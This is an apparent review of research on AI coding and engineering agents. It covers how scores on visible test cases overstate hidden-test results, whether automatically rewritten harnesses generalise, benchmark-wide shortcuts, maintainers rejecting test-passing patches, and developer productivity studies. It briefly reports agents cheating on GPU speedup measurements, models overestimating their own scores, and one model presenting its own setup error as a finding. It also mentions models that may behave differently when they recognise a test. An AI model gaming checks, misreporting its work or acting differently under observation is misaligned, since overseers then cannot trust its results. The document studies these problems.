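The results in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) seem to conflict with these. Experts wrote the benchmark's 26 long engineering tasks, which include speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. Agents have between 4 and 18 hours for each task. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. Scores run from 0% for the starting solution to 100% for an estimate of what is achievable, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 54.6%.

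On 21 tasks, the researchers could grade the finished work on both the visible and the hidden cases with the same rule. Scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases on average, but the 14 models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

Order can survive when levels don't. As with flawed tests, what matters is how much the loss varies between models, compared with the real differences between them. Suppose that a model's visible score is its hidden score $H$ plus a gap $g$, and that the gap is unrelated to how good the model is. The correlation between visible and hidden scores is then

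$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{Var}(g)/\mathrm{Var}(H)}}$$

The 14 models tested on OWE-Bench have average scores ranging from 1.1% to 54.6%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the gaps between their visible and held-out scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be about 0.94. With the same gaps, the correlation would fall to 0.45 among models whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points. The high correlation in OWE-Bench therefore depends heavily on the wide range of models, and shouldn't be expected among models with similar scores.

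Gemini 4 Argon ranks eighth in OWE-Bench but would rank fifth by visible scores. Its visible scores were 35 points above its hidden ones, about twice the typical gap. In a task with technical drawings, its best attempt rebuilt both example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and 0 for a bracket because it missed details that weren't in the examples.

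The correlation of 0.96 is also based on averages over many attempts, which vary much less than single runs. Visible scores were a weaker guide to single attempts. When the researchers picked the attempt with the best visible score from each model's eight attempts at a task, its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than a random attempt's, about half the gain from picking by hidden score. AgentSWE's finding also concerns single runs, and only those with visible scores between 90 and 100, a range too narrow to separate good agents from bad ones.

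Coverage is the other main difference. OWE-Bench includes several relationships between visible and hidden cases, and the gap depends on which one applies:

| Visible cases | Example | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the hidden cases | Designing concrete buildings | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | Rebuilding parts from drawings | 20.9 points |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | Detecting faults in machines not in the data | 23.8 points |

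On five of the nine tasks with similar cases, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The third row's average depends heavily on two tasks that require agents to work on new machines or new regions, and is 9.0 without them. On the machine-fault task, every attempt had a perfect visible score, so the visible cases could not rank attempts. Across the 21 tasks, the larger the gap, the less useful visible scores were for picking the best attempt (a rank correlation of −0.81). AgentSWE's Creation tasks are most like those in the third row, because their hidden cases deliberately test requirements that the visible ones omit.

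Visible scores can also fail to rank agents because nearly all agents pass the visible tests. In *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), eight coding agents worked on 119 tasks in scientific software and could run a set of visible tests. They scored between 93% and 100% on those tests, a difference of about eight tasks. Their average scores on the hidden tests ranged from 52% to 76%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out to only about 0.4, which could be chance with eight agents.

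More checking doesn't close the gap between visible and hidden scores if the checks resemble the visible cases. Cole and colleagues had agents spend another hour on finished solutions to two tasks. In one condition, they told the agents to test every change on the visible cases and keep it only if it helped. Agents then left their work unchanged more often, but hidden scores did not improve. The researchers also asked 14 models to predict their hidden scores, and all 14 overestimated them, by 21 points on average.

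### Do rewritten harnesses work on new tasks?

Held-out tests are especially important when software rewrites an agent's harness automatically, because the process may try dozens of versions and keep whichever scores best. The process can overfit, and its repeated attempts can also look like progress. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They let a model revise a harness over five rounds using test results from 89 tasks, then reported the harness's score on those same tasks.

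Averaged over three models, the chosen harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. Five rounds of revising the harness solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, but five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%. Most of the apparent benefit of revising the harness came from having more attempts. When the researchers tuned harnesses on some tasks and tested them on others, the improvements generalized poorly.

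Results were better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation that require agents to adapt to unfamiliar dynamics. Revising the harness gave a score 80% higher than using the same budget to refine attempts with a fixed harness. This is a relative increase, as a rise from 10% to 18% would be. More importantly, the process revised a separate harness for each game, using feedback from that game. The result therefore shows that an agent can adapt to a new game while playing it, but not that a harness developed on one game works on another. Showing that would require freezing the harness and testing it on games not used to develop it.

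Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested frozen agents on new material. Their system starts with a simple research agent called AIDE, which improves code by repeatedly editing it and measuring the result. A second agent then rewrites AIDE's own code. It keeps a rewrite only if it does better on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. Each version sees one set of scores as it works, but a separate, hidden set determines whether it is kept. Every version has the same budget, so none can win by using a larger one.

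In an eight-day run, the system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. That number is biased upward, as it is the highest of many noisy results on one set of tasks. One change also repaired a faulty scoring script, which could raise the hidden score without making the agent better at research. The final agent therefore needed a test on tasks that had no influence on the selection, and the researchers used four external benchmarks:

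| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain among the selection tasks? | Better of the two rewritten agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 10 | Yes | Final version |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 18 | Yes | Final version |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 22 | Yes | Earlier version |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 1 | No | Earlier version |

Both rewritten agents beat the original on all four benchmarks, and the final one matched or beat an agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. These improvements transferred much better than those in the harness experiments on Terminal-Bench. The hidden scores and the variety of selection tasks are plausible reasons, since a trick for one kind of task would barely raise the average score. Some of the changes were also general, such as keeping prompts short and trying several strategies instead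 of always refining the best solution so far.

In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the first three benchmarks test new tasks in familiar domains, and only the weather benchmark tests a new domain. Both rewritten agents found nearly the same improvement on the weather benchmark in all three attempts, but that benchmark has only one task. The earlier version also did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so later rewrites that raised the selection score did not always help elsewhere. All these results come from agents produced in one run.

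The researchers also measured cheating on a kind of task that was not used for selection. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, which were first measured on their own. The researchers then checked how much of the speedup remained when the programs were part of a real training job. Cheating fell from about 21 of 38 test cases (55%) for the original agent to about 12 (32%) for the final one. If the cases were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, nearly as large as the 23-point drop. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that the score will depend on hidden data and that general solutions are better, which may explain some of the change.

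### Shortcuts that new tasks cannot expose

New tasks from the same benchmark have the same file layout, tool names and message formats as the old ones. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut on this basis. A task-specific shortcut, such as a rule that recognizes one question and opens the right document, depends on a particular task. A benchmark-wide shortcut depends on a pattern in the protocol that all the tasks share.

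One example comes from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. Many answers depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars. In this collection, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A harness that has the model check the line before each table will therefore do well, even on held-out questions. It may do badly on documents that put the units in a footnote.

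Held-out tasks detect task-specific shortcuts but not benchmark-wide ones. Suppose a harness gains 3 points from real improvements, 5 from task-specific shortcuts and 4 from a benchmark-wide shortcut.

| Test | Real improvement | Task-specific | Benchmark-wide | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used for tuning | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| New tasks, same protocol | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| New tasks, changed protocol | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

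The drop from 12 to 7 points shows the effect of task-specific shortcuts. More than half of the remaining 7 points would disappear under another protocol, so a developer who stopped testing here would wrongly conclude that all 7 were real.

To measure this, Zhu and colleagues keep the tasks, answers and scoring the same and change only how the benchmark presents them. If $R$ is the score on the released benchmark, $R_b$ the score under changed protocol $b$, $H_0$ the starting harness and $H$ the tuned one, the lost gain is

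$$\Delta_b = [R(H)-R(H_0)] - [R_b(H)-R_b(H_0)]$$

The lost gain is the tuned harness's gain over the starting harness on the released benchmark, minus its gain under the changed protocol. Both gains are measured against the starting harness because the change may make the tasks harder or easier for any harness. A negative lost gain means that the tuned harness had a larger advantage after the change.

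The CHASE method uses two coding agents. The first edits the harness to raise its score, and the second looks for a protocol change that removes as much of the resulting gain as possible. Automatic checks reject any protocol change that alters the tasks, and the loss must be confirmed on a set of fresh tasks. Confirmed changes go into an archive, and the first agent may then keep a new harness only if no archived change reduces its gain by more than 5 points.

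The researchers tested CHASE, a method for tuning harnesses, on the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, using 30 for development and keeping 21 for a final test with five runs per task. The archived change put the issue text between a pair of tags and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output, without removing any information. The researchers compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, another tuning method that also checks its results on separate tasks but never changes the protocol.

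| Harness | Released protocol | Changed protocol | Gain, released | Gain, changed | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 56.19% | 57.14% | | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76% | 60.95% | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 67.62% | 67.62% | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

HarnessEvolve kept less than half of its gain and CHASE kept 92%, but these percentages depend on very few runs. Each score comes from 105 runs. HarnessEvolve's gain shrank by five runs because the tuned harness solved four fewer after the change and the starting harness solved one more. CHASE's tuned harness solved 71 runs in both conditions, so its gain shrank only because of the starting harness's one extra success.

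Differences this small could easily be chance. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, the researchers used 45 questions with five runs each to calculate intervals for the lost gain. The intervals extended 6 to 9 points either way, and would probably be wider with only 21 tasks. The intervals for the difference in score between CHASE and HarnessEvolve on the coding tasks also include zero. CHASE's gain over the starting harness is better supported, although its interval is wide, from about 2 to 23 points.

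The design of the comparison also favors CHASE. The second agent found the change while attacking an earlier CHASE harness, and the final CHASE harness was chosen only after withstanding that change. Its result is similar to that of an agent tested on a perturbation it has practiced. HarnessEvolve never encountered the change. A fairer test would use a change new to both methods.

Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark of accounting questions, provides stronger evidence that held-out tasks can miss a shortcut. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, they could also build a version without them. With the shortcuts present, HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points (from 81.9% to 93.6%) on 208 tasks that no method had used for tuning. Without them, it gained only 3.0 points. The 8.7-point difference has a 95% interval of 2.4 to 14.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. CHASE gained 5.3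 points with the shortcuts and 23.1 without them. Since the shortcuts are artificial, the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in real benchmarks.

Ordinary held-out tasks are still useful because they expose some failures without a change of protocol. On FinanceBench, another tuning method, Meta-Harness, chose the highest-scoring of nine candidate harnesses on 30 questions. That harness scored 3.3 points above the starting harness on those questions but 9.8 points below it on 45 new ones.

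A benchmark-wide pattern, like ALFWorld's list of permitted commands, is safe to rely on wherever it will always be present. For example, a company's documents may always state units above the table. The shortcut matters when someone takes the gain as evidence that the harness will help with other documents or tools.

CHASE can also protect only against changes its second agent thinks of. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the gain could depend on shortcuts, but the proof assumes that some combination of the archived changes removes every shortcut, and nobody can check this for a real benchmark. CHASE also uses the same tests in every version of the benchmark, so a harness that gains by passing weak tests with incomplete fixes would keep its entire gain.

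## Do benchmark gains show up in real work?

Changing a benchmark's protocol still leaves code graded by tests, whereas in most real software projects a person reads the code and decides whether to use it. Most claims about coding agents are about that kind of work, which even a private repository doesn't fully represent if tests are still used for grading. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge patches that pass the tests, and have measured what developers get done with agents.

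### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

In March, METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of four active maintainers, the developers who approve changes to a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that passed the tests. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they would in their normal work.

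The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, so some of their rejections come from differences in taste or standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The test scores were 34.9 points higher than the acceptance rates before this correction and 24.2 points higher after it, which implies roughly these averages for the five models:

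| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58% |
| Patch passes and a maintainer accepts it | 23% |
| The same, divided by 0.68 | 33% |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the correction. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

The correction is less certain than the gap itself. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. With that margin alone, the corrected share of acceptable patches could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, correcting for both kinds of grading error would give 51% instead of 58%. On the other hand, maintainers may have recognized some human patches, because the code is already in their projects.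 That would make the baseline too high and the agents' corrected scores too low.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, although some of the tests are too strict. In a small check of 27 issues, maintainers found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or were of too low quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, and both conditions favored the agents.

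### Did acceptance rise with the benchmark score?

The types of failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 then passed more tests than 3.7 Sonnet but barely increased the share of tasks with an accepted patch, as maintainers rejected many of the newly passing patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

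Across all five models, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected acceptance rate. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be zero or as large as 20. It shrinks to 4.1 points among models that were the best available at their release, and in scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much of the models' work is acceptable, but it leaves open whether they overstate the rate of progress.

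The gap looks larger when METR converts the results to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work is scored by tests and 8 minutes when it is judged by maintainers. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only in broad ranges.

### An earlier test on larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found an even wider gap. It used 18 issues that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, drawn from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches in full, including documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests, and found that none was ready to merge.

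Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one was missing core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, so they were still useful drafts.

None of the four passing patches was acceptable, but with so few patches the true share of acceptable ones could still be as high as about 50%, so this result doesn't contradict the later one. The tasks were also much larger than in the later maintainers' study, with the average human patch changing more than 500 lines, compared with about 17. Reviewers in the later study also ignored missing tests.

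### Newer models on an employer's tasks

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on tasks from their own research organization, Epoch. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the result of every task.

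One of the failures would be hard to catch with an automatic test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the length of the models' responses, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its setup.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

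Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score down, so the average may understate how fast models are improving at real work.

In 2025, the best agent automated only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though agents have improved a great deal since then. According to Scale AI, 45.6% of failed submissions were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or had unusable files. Unit tests tend to miss these kinds of failure.

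### Success and speed are different quantities

A success rate measures how often an agent finishes a task alone. A productivity study measures how long a person takes with the agent's help, and that also depends on the time spent giving instructions and checking the work. Suppose that a person would need time $T$ to do a task alone, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructions and checking take time $w$. If a failed attempt is useless and a successful one needs no changes, the expected time is

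$$E = w + (1-p)\,T$$

An agent that succeeds half the time can speed up or slow down a one-hour task, depending on how long a person spends instructing it and checking its work. If that takes 10 minutes and the person does the task themselves whenever the agent fails, the expected time is 40 minutes, which is 1.5 times as fast as working alone. If it takes 35 minutes, the expected time is 65 minutes, five minutes longer than working alone.

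In METR's 2025 review, staff estimated that the agent's 15 patches would take 42 minutes each to fix, while the original work took 1.3 hours per task. Using the agent would therefore save about 36 minutes per task, but writing instructions and reviewing its work could easily take up most of that time.

### What happened when developers used agents?

In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. Yet the developers took longer on tasks where they could use AI.

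METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

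Neither result from the second experiment rules out zero effect, but METR believes both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to report the time for each task.

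A fixed task prevents participants from choosing work that suits the experiment. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

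This is direct evidence that a newer model can help people work faster. But the study covered a single task with a clear numerical goal, much like a benchmark task, and it had no group working without AI. The speedup also can't be compared with a rise in benchmark score, because no general formula converts percentage points into hours saved.

### More code, but not much more finished work

Company records cover many more people than these experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison isolates the effect of the tools only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without them.

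After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of completed issues and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues did not become noticeably larger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take.

Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits the maintainers' rejection of many passing patches, since code that needs more correction takes longer to review. The records end in March 2026, so they can't show whether later models have eased the problem.

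Other measures give much higher numbers. In a February analysis, METR (2026) had a model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. Estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged such gains before.

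Large time savings on some tasks can add up to a small gain overall. METR (2026) calculates that if tasks making up 11% of work become five times as fast, total output rises by only about 10%, assuming people keep doing every task in the same proportions. If they can shift toward the faster tasks, a standard economic model gives about 17%. That is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from tasks people chose to give to Claude, and they tend to choose those where it helps most.

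Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of research, but calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with this conclusion. Chen and Stratton's results give reason to doubt that the amount of code is a good measure of finished work, though the average firm may use agents less effectively than Anthropic does.

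### Models that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. If it acts more carefully when it suspects a test, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Evaluators can look for such suspicions in the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this check may be getting less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored seem to be weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

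### Do benchmarks understate what agents can do?

In some ways, benchmarks are harder than real work. OpenAI observes that the issues and pull requests behind coding benchmarks come from collaboration, often with long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A benchmark usually gives the agent only the written issue and one attempt. A human contributor who misunderstood the issue could ask a question or revise the patch after review.

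In METR's maintainer study and its 2025 review, agents had one attempt, while the human patches used as a baseline had generally been through code review before the projects accepted them. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Epoch's tests also measure whether models can finish the work on their own.

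In the productivity experiments and the company data, developers could correct an agent, ask it to try again or discard its work, so the results include both the benefit of this feedback and the time it took. In early 2025, the time outweighed the benefit for the developers METR studied, even though they knew their projects well. For the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, the extra review offset much of the gain from faster coding.

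None of these studies asked the agents to revise their patches using the maintainers' comments. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. That would show how many of the rejected patches could be made acceptable after a few comments, and how much of the maintainers' time those comments would take.
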